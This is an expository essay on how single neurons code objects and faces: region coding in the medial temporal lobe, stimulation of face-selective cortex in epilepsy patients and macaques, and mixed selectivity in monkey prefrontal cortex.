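Cao's group proposes that the medial temporal lobe converts these axes into a more selective code, called region coding, in which a neuron fires to whatever falls inside one region of the feature space and stays near its baseline for everything outside. Exaggerating a face along an axis makes an axis-coding neuron fire more, but it may move the face out of a region-coding neuron's region, and that neuron's firing would then drop to near its baseline. No weighted sum of features produces that pattern, so region coding is nonlinear.

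In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for both codes in patients with epilepsy. Fourteen patients with electrodes in visual cortex saw 500 photographs from 50 categories, including dogs, cars and fruit, and pressed a button whenever a picture repeated. Because the contacts there were too large to pick out single neurons, the team measured the power of the signal between 70 and 170 hertz, which reflects the average firing of nearby neurons.

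An image-recognition network supplied a list of visual features for each photograph. For every contact that responded to pictures, the team fitted weights to these features on half of the photographs and tested whether the weighted sum predicted the activity evoked by the other half. The prediction was better than chance at 41% of these contacts in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right. The share was 25% in the left inferior temporal gyrus, a neighbouring strip of visual cortex, and significantly lower in the right. In the anterior hippocampus it was 18% on the left and 16% on the right, which is only four contacts on each side. In the posterior hippocampus and the amygdala, the share was no higher than expected by chance.

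To find regions, the team combined the axes from the fusiform gyrus into a two-dimensional map, with one axis running from natural to artificial and the other from living to non-living. For each of 928 single neurons from the medial temporal lobes of 20 patients, they plotted the firing rate at every photograph's position on the map and smoothed the result into a continuous surface. They shuffled the photographs 1,000 times to see how high the surface would rise by chance, and kept the places where the real surface exceeded 99% of the shuffled ones. They counted a neuron as region-coding if these places formed a patch covering more than 2.5% of the map.

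This procedure picked out 106 of the 928 neurons, or 11%. The team assumed that 5%, or about 46, would pass by chance, so the excess is real, but many of the 106 may be false positives. The team found region coding again with a second set of photographs. They also found that activity in the medial temporal lobe was more closely synchronised with the axis-coding contacts in visual cortex than with other contacts there, as expected if region coding is built from the axes. *A neural computational framework for face processing* describes the same arrangement for faces and adds recordings from a macaque.

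In an earlier study by the group, *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) found region coding in 89 of 874 neurons and axis coding in only 3%, which is below the chance rate. One photograph was categorized as "apple" but showed a room with pictures of apples in it, and the network placed it among the indoor scenes with chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph. The neuron seems to have followed how the picture looked, although people also expect to find chairs in a room.

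### The evidence from faces

*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to the Aniston neuron. Twelve patients saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Of 1,577 neurons, 155 distinguished between the celebrities, and 102 of these responded to more than one, usually two or three. For 42 of the 102, all the preferred celebrities fell within a single region of a face map, which means that a face-recognition network represented their faces similarly.

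People who look alike may also be connected in other ways. Five of the patients therefore rated how closely they associated each pair of celebrities and how similar the two looked. The two ratings were correlated (r = 0.40), which makes the explanations hard to separate. Among 62 neurons from these patients, the preferred celebrities stood out for visual similarity alone in 16, for association alone in 6, for both in 21 and for neither in 19. Cao's group therefore accepts that some neurons follow associations but claims that others do not.

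Unfamiliar faces are a cleaner test because patients have no history with strangers. The group showed 144 photographs of strangers, many of them twins or other relatives, and placed them on the same map as the celebrities. For 26 neurons, some strangers fell inside the region defined by the celebrities, and these evoked slightly more firing than the other strangers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In another experiment, 61 of 658 neurons had regions for computer-generated faces.

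### Quian Quiroga's objections

Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that many of the responses in this study of faces could be false positives. Patients saw each photograph only once, and the criterion for a response was two standard deviations, compared with five in the 2005 study.

The numbers support this to some extent. Cao and colleagues required a celebrity to evoke firing two standard deviations above the neuron's average for all 50. If the 50 averages varied by chance alone, in a bell curve, about two-thirds of neurons would have at least one celebrity above that threshold. The stricter filter was an earlier statistical test, which lets through 5% of unselective neurons. That is about 79 out of 1,577, or half of the 155 neurons that the group reported. The group also counted how often the celebrities' names occurred together on web pages, a measure that had picked up associations in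 earlier recordings of concept cells. Worryingly, it found nothing unusual about the pairs that shared a neuron, even among neurons whose preferred celebrities did not look alike.

Still, each celebrity appeared in ten different photographs, so the average response to one person draws on more than one trial. False positives also don't easily explain why the celebrities that a single neuron responds to so often look alike. Cao and colleagues found the same mixture of visual and associative neurons when they reanalysed another laboratory's recordings of well-established identity neurons.

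Arruda and Quian Quiroga also find the regions arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses to many faces inside them and strong responses to many outside. This may be partly because the group that made the map flattened thousands of network features into two dimensions with a method that keeps similar faces close together but distorts larger distances, so a compact region could look irregular. The group reports similar results without the flattening, but that doesn't explain the strong responses outside a region, which count against the idea that a region fully describes what a neuron does.

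The objection about timing is weaker. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a delay of 438 milliseconds, which they consider too long for visual perception. But that delay was measured in neurons that responded to only one celebrity. Neurons that responded to visually similar celebrities did so after 264 milliseconds, sooner than those that responded to associated celebrities, which took 387. Even 264 milliseconds is more than 100 milliseconds after activity begins in the fusiform gyrus, so the patient could already have recognised the face.

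Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that associations between the faces, rather than shared features, could still be producing the regions. They point to the neuron that fired to the *Rocky* actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who do not look alike. This is a good example of a neuron that follows associations, but Cao's group already agrees that such neurons exist. The responses to strangers are harder to explain by association, unless the strangers reminded patients of people they knew.

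The 2026 study of objects came out three months before this critique, which does not discuss it, but some of the objections still apply. Its patients also saw each picture once. The objection to the two-standard-deviation threshold does not apply, because the group selected region-coding neurons by shuffling, not by the height of their responses. Irregular regions remain a problem, since a typical one contained 20 to 30 pictures from 10 to 15 categories, or about two of the ten pictures in each. The study's timing also cannot separate seeing from remembering, because the group counted spikes from 250 to 1,250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is long enough to include both.

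This study is also less able than the study of faces to separate appearance from meaning, because whether something is alive or made by people is part of both what it is and how it looks. Cao and colleagues describe the objects in a region as sharing "perceptual and conceptual similarities".

### A name and a lookalike

The two accounts make different predictions about a neuron that responds to photographs of Jennifer Aniston:

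| What the patient sees | If the neuron has a visual region | If the neuron follows meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who looks like Aniston | It fires | It stays silent, unless the patient takes the stranger for Aniston |
| Someone associated with Aniston who looks different | It stays silent | It may fire |
| The written name "Jennifer Aniston" | It stays silent, because letters look nothing like a face | It fires |

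Responses to names are the best evidence that concept cells follow meaning. A neuron reported in 2005 responded to both Halle Berry's face and the letters of her name, which no single region of a face map contains. But in the recordings made around a night's sleep, only 27% of the selective neurons also responded to the written name. The others might respond to a region of a visual map, or they might be concept cells whose response to the name was too weak to detect. Cao's group showed its patients only pictures, so we don't know from its experiments which of its region-coding neurons would respond to a name.

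Lookalikes are harder to interpret because patients can mistake one for another. The unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the similar-looking Baha'i Temple could have been following appearance, but its response fits meaning equally well because the patient had confused the two buildings. An experiment on lookalikes would have to ask patients whom they thought they were seeing, and repeat each picture often enough to measure a single neuron's response reliably. If the same neurons were also tested with names and with associated people who look different, most could be classified as following either meaning or appearance.

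The two accounts could each be true of different neurons. Cao's group suggests that region-coding neurons are an intermediate stage between the axis-coding neurons of visual cortex and the neurons that respond to one person. The shorter delays of the region-coding neurons would fit this.

The difference affects how an observer should label a neuron. If the neuron follows meaning, "Jennifer Aniston" is a reasonable label, though the observer would have to add the people and things the patient associates with her. If it has a visual region, her name is wrong even if she is the only person in the experiment who makes it fire, because a stranger with a similar face would also make it fire. The correct label would describe the region, and there may be no word for it. That label would also depend on the map. The face map changes with the set of pictures, and the group found fewer region-coding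 neurons when it built the map with networks trained on objects instead of faces. Two observers using different pictures or networks could therefore draw different boundaries around the same neuron's responses.

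## Stimulating face-selective cortex

The work on concept cells and face cells described so far relied on recording, which cannot show whether the rest of the brain uses a neuron's firing. Suppose neuron A responds to faces and drives the regions that produce the experience of seeing one. Neuron B receives a copy of A's signal, but its output has no effect on seeing. Both neurons are selective for faces, and a decoder trained on either one could detect when a face is on the screen, but losing B would not change how the person sees faces.

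Information is causally used, and not merely decodable, if changing the neural firing that carries it changes what a person or animal perceives, remembers or does. To test this, an experimenter has to change that firing and watch what happens. Some patients with epilepsy already have electrodes implanted in their brains that make this possible. Before surgery, doctors pass small currents through these electrodes to find where stimulation brings on the sensations of a seizure, and to map the functions of tissue near the planned cut.

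Many of the clearest experiments of this kind have targeted the face-selective patches of visual cortex. In humans, some of these patches lie in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) point out in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* that even a weak current excites many neurons at once, so the method works best where neighbouring neurons have similar preferences. Face-selective neurons suit the method because they sit together in fairly large clusters.

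### What the current does

In most of the human cases, the electrodes are metal discs about two millimetres across that lie on the surface of the cortex. A current of a few milliamps passes between two neighbouring discs for one to three seconds, in brief pulses 50 times a second. Roughly half a million neurons lie under each disc. The current also sets off spikes in axons, the fibres that connect neurons, and these spikes carry its effects to other regions.

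A single-patient study from 2024, *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, measured how far the effects of stimulating face-selective cortex spread. The team stimulated four face-selective regions in turn, three in the right hemisphere and one in the left, while recording from the others. Each time, face-selective activity fell at several distant sites in both hemispheres.

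A current can excite neurons in one place and suppress or scramble activity in another. It may add spikes that the rest of the brain treats as a sign that a face is present. It may also disrupt the signal that neurons were carrying, by forcing many of them to fire together in a pattern that no real picture would produce. When a patient reports that something looks different, the experimenter usually doesn't know which of the two has happened.

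### Patients who saw faces change

The best-known patient is a 45-year-old man whose brain the neurologist Josef Parvizi and his colleagues at Stanford University stimulated in a 2012 study. Brain scans and electrical recordings both showed two face-selective spots in his right fusiform gyrus, about a centimetre apart. Parvizi's team passed a current between them while the man looked at people in the room.

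*Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, by Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, quotes a patient who was looking at someone's face when his face-selective cortex was stimulated: "You just turned into somebody else, your face metamorphosed." He saw the nose sag and move to the left. He explained afterwards that he had seen a distorted version of the face in front of him, not another person's intact face. Faces changed during the seven trials with current at the face-selective electrodes, but not during four sham trials, which followed the same routine with the current at zero, or during three trials at a nearby pair of electrodes that was not face-selective.

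There is much less evidence that objects were spared. The man looked at a television in one trial and, in another, at a balloon with writing on it. He noticed small changes in both that he couldn't describe, but nothing like the changes he saw in faces. The current had no clear effect on his ability to name famous people in photographs. He got one of five wrong with the current on and two of five wrong with it off.

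Rangarajan and colleagues included this man in a study of ten patients, five with electrodes on the right side and five with electrodes on the left. They first showed pictures of faces and other things to nine of the ten and measured how strongly each site preferred faces. Their index, which Afraz and colleagues also used in monkeys, is

d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √[(variance for faces + variance for non-faces) / 2].

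If a site's responses average 6 for faces and 3 for other things, with a standard deviation of 2 for both, d′ is 1.5. A site whose average response is the same for both has a d′ of zero.

The patients then looked at people and objects in the room and described anything that changed:

| | Right fusiform gyrus | Left fusiform gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5 | 5 |
| Electrode sites | 26 | 30 |
| Sites that responded selectively to faces | 13 | 12 |
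| Patients who saw a face change | 5 | 0 |

During stimulation of face-selective cortex on the right side of the brain, one patient thought a woman's nose had grown larger, another saw a chin droop, and a third said it was "almost like you were a cat". During stimulation on the left, patients saw lights, sparkles or a loss of color. One saw birds around the doctor's face, as in a Disney film, but the face stayed intact. Another noticed no effect.

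From the recordings alone, one would have expected stimulation to have similar effects on the two sides. Sites where stimulation changed how a face looked did tend to have a higher selectivity index (d′), but the index predicted the effects at individual sites poorly. Stimulating several strongly selective sites on the left did not change how faces looked, while stimulating some sites on the right did, even though those sites were not face-selective.

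The patients were asked to describe how things looked, and the left fusiform gyrus may have a different role. Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that as language became concentrated in the left hemisphere, face-selective regions there took on functions such as retrieving a person's name. Earlier studies had found that stimulating the left side made patients worse at naming faces, but this study didn't include a naming task.

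Studies of this kind also depend on patients being able to describe a strange, brief experience. Average IQ was 112 in the right-side group and 86.5 in the left-side group, but only three right-side and two left-side patients had taken the test. Rangarajan and colleagues doubt that IQ explains the difference in the groups' reports, because the left-side patients had no trouble describing lights and colors.

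### Faces where there were none

If the current only disrupts face processing, it should have no noticeable effect when no face is in view. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues tested this in a 26-year-old Japanese man with 256 implanted electrodes, including 20 beneath each hemisphere (*Facephenes and rainbows*, 2017).

The team first recorded the man's brain activity while he looked at pictures. According to their account for young readers, *How Can We Trick the Brain Into Seeing Rainbows and Faces?* (2019), these showed faces, body parts, digits, two kinds of Japanese characters, line drawings and objects. There were 20 images of each type, and each appeared for a fifth of a second. Some electrodes responded mainly to faces, and nearby ones responded more to color. The team then stimulated one pair of electrodes of each kind while he looked at a black box, a ball, a sheet of paper with a character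 on it, and the face of one of the doctors.

With the face pair switched on, he saw a face on the box, on the ball and on the paper. Discover's *Facephenes* quotes his description of the ball: "I see an eye, an eye and a mouth, sideways." The features on the box lasted about a second. The doctor's face changed, from the eyes down to the mouth, until it resembled an anime character. With the color pair switched on, he saw rainbows on all three objects and on the doctor's face. Schalk and colleagues call the illusory faces "facephenes", after phosphenes, the flashes of light that people often see when a current reaches visual cortex. Discover places the face electrodes on the left side of the brain, but the numbering on the team's map puts them on the right, which agrees with the results from the ten Stanford patients.

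Parvizi's patient saw faces distort, while Schalk's patient saw new ones. One possible explanation, raised in Discover, is that only certain people see facephenes. A simpler one is that the result depends on what the patient is looking at. Schalk's patient also saw a real face change when he looked at one, and he saw extra faces only on things that had none. Parvizi's patient looked at only two objects, once each.

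Another case supports this explanation. *A face identity hallucination (palinopsia) generated by intracerebral stimulation* describes a young woman, MB, with an electrode inside her right fusiform gyrus. When she looked at a face during stimulation, she saw part of another person's face blended into it. When she looked at a scene or an object, she saw a face on top of it. Two of the Stanford patients also had both kinds of experience. One saw a human face in a black spot on top of a television. On another trial with the same pair of electrodes, he saw something like movement in the eyes of the person he was looking at.

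So the current may add a rough signal for "face", which merges with a real face if there is one and otherwise appears over whatever is in view. If so, stimulation in these cases excites the cortex more than it disrupts it. It is still odd that Parvizi's patient saw no face on the television or the balloon, but two trials are too few to show that he never would, and his electrodes may have sent the current through different fibres. Rangarajan and colleagues also think that instructions matter. Patients in other studies have seen faces while looking at a blank surface, and have failed to name photographed faces when asked to.

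### Losing track of who someone is

Most of these patients described changes in how a face looked, but MB also confused the identities of the faces she saw. Stimulation rarely disturbs the recognition of individual people. *Intracerebral electrical stimulation to understand the neural basis*, a 2021 review, found only three detailed cases, including hers, each with electrodes at a different site in the right hemisphere.

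The site furthest back is the inferior occipital gyrus. In *Focal electrical intracerebral stimulation of a face-sensitive area causes transient prosopagnosia*, stimulating it made a patient temporarily unable to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. A later review, *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, describes a patient known as KV who could not tell unfamiliar faces apart while the current was on. In a recording test, KV watched faces appear six times a second, either one face repeatedly or a different face each time. A site that responds more strongly to the changing faces must be sensitive to the differences between them. The contact with the largest difference in response was one of the two where stimulation caused KV's difficulty. Similarly, one of MB's 137 contacts had by far the largest responses both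 to faces in general and to changes of identity, and it was one of the pair where stimulation produced the hallucinations.

Those two patients are the best evidence that the brain causally uses a signal about individual faces, not just about the presence of a face. In these patients, recordings and stimulation also agreed much better than they did in the left fusiform gyrus.

Further forward, in the anterior fusiform gyrus, the effects look more like a failure of memory. Volfart, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Intracerebral electrical stimulation of the right anterior fusiform gyrus*, report that stimulation there impairs the recognition of face identity. An earlier patient had failed to name faces during stimulation at this site, but a person can recognise a face and still be unable to name it. A conference abstract about a patient called DN, also titled *Intracerebral electrical stimulation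 of the right anterior fusiform gyrus*, raises that problem and reports an impairment in recognising famous people that was specific to faces. According to the 2021 review, stimulation in this region did not change how faces looked, but afterwards the patient could not remember having seen the pictures.

### Monkeys judging pictures

Monkeys can't describe how a face looks to them, but they can do thousands of trials. Afraz and colleagues trained two macaques to decide whether a picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds with varying amounts of visual noise, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drop of juice, but when the picture was pure noise, the monkey got juice half the time whatever it chose.

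The team lowered a fine electrode into inferotemporal cortex and measured the face selectivity of small groups of neurons along its path. They then stimulated 31 sites where face selectivity (d′) was above 1 and 55 sites where it was lower. The current was 50 microamps, about a sixtieth of the three milliamps that Parvizi's patient received, and lasted 50 milliseconds.

To measure the effect, they fitted a curve to the monkey's choices. For one stimulation period it has the form

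P(face) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λI)),

where x runs from −100 for a clear picture of something else, through 0 for pure noise, to 100 for a clear face. I is 1 if the current is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.1 and λ is 1. Without current, the monkey calls pure noise a face half the time. With current, it does so 73% of the time. The shift is λ/b, or 10, so the current has the same effect as making the picture ten points more face-like.

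Stimulation shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did the same at one of the other 55, a site that had only just missed the cutoff for face selectivity. It never shifted choices the other way. More selective sites showed larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture. Shifts were also larger where the neurons within half a millimetre preferred faces too. Unlike in the human cases, the left and right hemispheres gave similar results, with ten effective sites on one side and nine on the other.

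Two results make it unlikely that the monkeys noticed the current, for example as a flash of light, and learned to answer "face" whenever they felt it. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* raises this worry about all experiments of this type. First, a current in the first 50 milliseconds, before signals from the eye normally reach this part of the brain, should be just as noticeable as a later one, but its effect did not depend on how face-selective the site was. Second, the monkeys lost juice in proportion to how far the later currents shifted their choices, so answering "face" was a bad strategy.

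Face cells also respond weakly to round objects such as apples and clocks. In a 2017 experiment described by Caltech, Doris Tsao, Sebastian Moeller and their colleagues tested whether the brain uses those weak responses to see such objects. A monkey saw two pictures, one after the other, and had to look left if they were identical and right if they differed. When the team stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces, the monkey almost always answered that they were different.

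The current also changed the monkeys' answers about cartoon faces, Mooney faces (images in pure black and white) and even apples. Some of these objects did not make neurons in the stimulated patch fire. The patch furthest back in the temporal lobe, which probably handles the earliest stage of face processing, did respond to them, so the current may have changed the answers by disturbing the wider network.

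Stimulation had a larger effect for faces when the chosen spot was more face-selective. The team found no such relationship for apples, citrus fruit, teapots and clocks, which is another reason to suspect that the effect on objects arose partly outside the patch. The currents reached 300 microamps, six times what Afraz and colleagues used.

A monkey that answers "different" doesn't reveal what it saw. The second apple may have looked like a different apple, or like the same apple with a face on it. If the monkey saw a face, stimulating the face patch would have added it without altering the apple, which would match what Schalk's patient described. But a facephene should appear on any object, and the current had a larger effect with some objects than with others. The monkey may also have answered "different" because the picture became harder to see.

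Other experiments temporarily silence a face patch with muscimol, a drug that suppresses firing. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* used this approach in macaques searching for faces or objects in natural scenes, and showed that detecting faces depends on one of the patches. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, from 2024, two macaques looked freely at pictures for ten seconds each, and silencing the middle face patch changed how their eyes moved over faces. These studies test whether a patch is needed, while the facephenes suggest that activity there can be enough to produce the impression of a face.

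The close match between a patch's selectivity and the effect of stimulating it may not extend far beyond faces. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated body-selective patches of monkey cortex, expecting to affect only judgements about bodies. They concluded that the effects depended on a complex mixture of factors.

### Whether decodable information is used

Decoders trained on activity in face-selective cortex can often distinguish between kinds of objects other than faces, which had led many researchers to doubt that the region is only for faces. Schalk and colleagues reply that their patient saw no change in the box or the ball beyond the face that appeared on it. If the region used its information about boxes and balls, they reason, stimulating it should have changed how those objects looked. They conclude that some regions contribute to only one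 mental process, and warn against assuming that whatever scientists can decode matters for behaviour.

The comparison between the two sites in this one man is the strongest part of their case. If the current had merely confused him, it should have had similar effects at both sites, but he saw faces when one was stimulated and rainbows when the other was, whatever he was looking at.

The inference from "the object looked the same" to "the brain does not use the information" is weaker. In code B, from the earlier example of cups and keys, an animal reads the picture from the sum of two neurons' firing rates and the color of the border from the difference between them. Suppose a current adds 5 spikes per second to both neurons. A cup with a blue border normally evokes rates of 0 and 5. With the current on, the rates are 5 and 10, which is the pattern for a key with a blue border. A cup with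 a red border likewise becomes a key with a red border. Because the current makes the animal see cups as keys but doesn't change the border color it sees, an experimenter might conclude that these neurons have nothing to do with color, even though they are the animal's only source of information about the border.

The same could happen in the fusiform gyrus. If most neurons at a site prefer faces, stimulating them all together gives a strong signal for "face". But telling a box from a ball might depend on which of those neurons fire more than others, and a current that raises all their firing rates by similar amounts would leave those differences nearly intact. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the pattern of firing, not just its level, or silence the site, and then measure whether the patient got worse at telling similar objects apart, since asking what the object looks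 like might miss a small loss.

Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, compared decoding and stimulation on a larger scale. They recorded from 357 sites in the temporal cortex of eight patients, and 48 of the sites responded selectively to human faces. A decoder using all the sites distinguished faces from other pictures in every patient. Without the face-selective sites, it worked in only two patients. So most of the usable information about faces was in a small set of sites.

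Only stimulation of the posterior fusiform gyrus seemed to affect how patients perceived faces, even though other areas also had face-selective sites. This supports the warning that decoding information from a brain area doesn't prove the brain uses it, but it doesn't show that the other sites do nothing. When doctors stimulated the anterior fusiform gyrus, the patient saw pictures normally but then had no memory of them. Doctors would have missed this effect if they had asked only about the pictures' appearance.

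A current at one face-selective site also changes activity at distant ones, so a change in how a face looks does not prove that the altered signal was in the tissue under the electrode. The experiments on monkeys' perception of apples raise the same difficulty, because stimulation affected the perception of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch. There is also very little human evidence. The claim about facephenes and rainbows comes from one man, and safety limits how many times doctors can stimulate anyone.

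Together, the human and monkey results make it very likely that activity in face-selective cortex contributes to seeing faces, but they are much weaker evidence that this is its only role.

### From a patch to single cells

Face-selective patches of cortex also contain neurons that are not face-selective. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports recordings from 78 units in five patients, all from tissue that brain scans and electrical signals had shown to be face-selective. Some units in every patient responded to places. A current strong enough to make someone see a face presumably drives these neurons too. The monkey face cells that use axis coding are tuned to different directions in face space, so a current through a patch also activates neurons that respond best to very different faces. The stimulation experiments therefore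 support the label "face" for the patch as a whole, but provide little evidence about whether a label for any one of its neurons is right.

To test individual labels, researchers must control chosen cells, which they can do in mice. In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and their colleagues at University College London studied place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations. The mice ran along a virtual corridor and learned to lick for a reward at one point in it. Their neurons contained two added proteins, one that glows when a cell is active and one that makes the cell fire when light strikes it. The team used a microscope to identify which cells fired where, then aimed a laser at a few chosen cells.

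When the team activated a small number of cells that represented the rewarded place, the mice tended to behave as though they were there. This supports the cells' labels much more strongly than a recording can, because the experimenters chose the cells by their labels and the labels correctly predicted what the mice would do. But the team activated the cells in groups, so the result doesn't show what any one cell contributes.

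Nobody appears to have done this with identified human concept cells. The laser method depends on adding genes to neurons, and doctors have no medical reason to do that to a patient's hippocampus. A microwire could deliver a current instead, but concept cells with the same preference don't seem to cluster as face cells do. The hippocampal wire that picked up a neuron responding to Vladimir Putin also picked up one responding to the Taj Mahal, and a current through it would probably activate both, along with many others that had been silent. Even activating only the intended cell might not help much. Waydo and colleagues estimated that up to five million neurons respond to each familiar thing, so a patient might notice nothing when one of them fires, even if all of them together bring Putin to mind.

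## Mixed selectivity in monkey prefrontal cortex

Being able to switch a single neuron on and off would help to test its label only if that label were simple. Many neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex don't seem to have a simple label. Their firing depends on what the monkey has seen, in what order, and what it will have to do next. Physiologists often came across such neurons but rarely analysed them because they were so hard to interpret. The argument that the brain needs these neurons starts with a problem that a linear readout can't solve using only two purely selective neurons.

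### Exactly one of two signals

Suppose neuron 1 fires when a light is on and neuron 2 fires when a tone is playing. If 1 means firing and 0 means silence, the four combinations of light and tone give the patterns (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). An animal has to press a lever when exactly one signal is on. This is the simplest form of the exclusive-or problem from the example of keys and borders.

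As in that example, no linear readout of the pure neurons can solve it. If each signal alone lifts the weighted total above the threshold, the two together lift it higher, so the readout also outputs "yes" when both are on.

A third neuron that fires only when both signals are on solves the problem. The readout can now use weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Light | Tone | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Weighted total | Answer |
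|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Neuron 3, which has nonlinear mixed selectivity, helps with more than this one task. There are 16 ways to divide four patterns into "yes" and "no". A linear readout of neurons 1 and 2 alone can make 14 of these divisions, failing only at "exactly one" and its opposite, "both or neither". Adding neuron 3 lets the readout make all 16.

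Real tasks can have the same structure. Miller and Fusi (2013), in *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind*, discuss an experiment in which monkeys learned that six pictures formed three pairs, then saw two pictures in turn and had to indicate whether they belonged together. With just two pairs, A with A′ and B with B′, the answer is "yes" for A then A′ and for B then B′, and "no" for A then B′ and for B then A′. A linear readout can't give those answers from neurons that each respond to a single picture. Adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the first picture was A makes this possible.

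### Two objects, two kinds of test

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) tested whether prefrontal neurons help in this way. They reanalysed recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had learned to remember two objects in order.

A monkey began each trial by grasping a bar and fixing its gaze on the centre of a screen. It saw one object and then a different one, with a short delay after each. One of two tests followed. In the recognition task, the monkey saw a second sequence and had to release the bar if it matched the first, or hold on until a matching sequence appeared. In the recall task, three objects appeared together, and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials, so a monkey could usually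 know which test was coming.

The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three. With two tasks, this gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues studied the neurons' firing before the test began, when the experimenters varied only the first object, the second object and the task.

Most of the neurons were selective for at least one of the three variables at some point in the trial, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

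### Decoding without average selectivity

The usual test of whether a neuron is selective for the task compares its average firing rate over all recognition trials with its average over all recall trials. This can miss information about the task. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for object A in the recognition task and object B in the recall task, and at 2 for the other two combinations. It averages 6 in both tasks, so the test finds no difference. But if other neurons show that the object was A, a rate of 10 means recognition and a rate of 2 means recall.

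Rigotti and colleagues removed the average selectivity from the data to find out how much information of this kind the population contained. For task type, they added noise to every neuron's responses so that its average response was the same in both tasks, while keeping the differences among individual conditions. They then trained a decoder to identify the task and tested it on trials not used in training.

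In this step, Rigotti and colleagues kept every neuron in the analysis but removed the part of each neuron's response that a conventional analysis would have detected. In The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano mistakenly describes the step as removing the activity of the neurons that responded selectively.

Before this step, peak decoding accuracy was nearly 100% for each of the three variables. Afterwards, the decoder identified the task only at chance level early in the trial. This is expected because the two tasks are the only conditions before any object appears, so removing the average difference between them leaves nothing to decode. Accuracy then rose as the monkey saw the first and second objects, approaching the level of the original data. It rose further when the decoder used more neurons. The team got similar results for the identity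 of each object, and also when they subtracted the whole linear part of every neuron's response instead of adding noise.

A linear readout can identify the task correctly in most conditions even if every neuron has the same average activity in both tasks. Every weighted sum of the neurons then has equal averages too, so no threshold can put all the recognition conditions on one side and all the recall conditions on the other. But with 24 conditions and enough diversity among the neurons, one condition with an extreme total on the wrong side can balance the averages while the other 23 fall on the correct side. With only four conditions, the best possible score is three out of four. Information of this kind therefore becomes easier to use as the number of conditions grows.

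### Counting what a readout can do

The large number of things a linear readout could do with these neurons depends on dimensionality, the number of independent directions over which the activity patterns spread. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) explain in *Why neurons mix* why this number is hard to measure in real recordings. If one averages the firing rates for each condition and counts the directions, the count almost always comes out at its maximum, because a finite number of noisy trials gives averages slightly off the true patterns, even if those patterns lie in a plane. Ignoring every direction in which the patterns vary less than the noise does usually gives too low a count, because the threshold depends on the largest component of the noise even when that component is harmless.

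Rigotti and colleagues instead counted what a readout could achieve. They chose a way of dividing the 24 conditions into "yes" and "no", trained a linear readout to produce those answers, and tested it on held-out trials. Repeating this for different divisions gave an estimate of Nc, the number of two-way classifications that a linear readout can carry out. Since that number grows exponentially with dimensionality, they calculated the dimensionality as

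d = log₂(Nc).

The maximum value of d is 24, reached when a readout can carry out all 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) ways of dividing the 24 conditions in two. This convention adds one to the number of directions to allow for the distance of the whole set of points from the origin, so the four corners of a tetrahedron count as four-dimensional and the corners of a square as three-dimensional. Rigotti and colleagues use the formula as an approximation when the number of inputs is large. In the example of the light and the tone, it correctly gives 4 for the three neurons, but for the two pure neurons it gives log₂(14), about 3.8, instead of the true value of 3.

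For comparison, they simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise. The dimensionality of such neurons' responses is low however many neurons there are. Four possible first objects add at most three dimensions, four possible second objects add three, and two tasks add one. With one more for the distance from the origin, the total is eight. In the middle of the second delay, the simulated neurons stayed below eight, while the recorded ones reached the maximum of 24. By the formula, eight dimensions allow 256 classifications, and 24 allow more than 65,000 times as many. In the first delay, when the monkey had seen one object and there were only eight conditions, the recorded neurons again reached the maximum and the simulated ones did not.

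To extend the curves beyond 237 neurons, the team added artificial ones. They made these by taking a recorded neuron and swapping the names of the objects, so that a neuron that had responded to A might now respond to B. This assumes the brain contains such neurons, which is plausible because the objects were arbitrary. Swapping names can't turn a pure neuron into a mixed one, and the team checked that it did not create extra dimensions. But because the artificial neurons are included, the figure of 24 describes a larger population inferred from the recordings, not just the recorded neurons.

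### A tidy code with the same dimensionality

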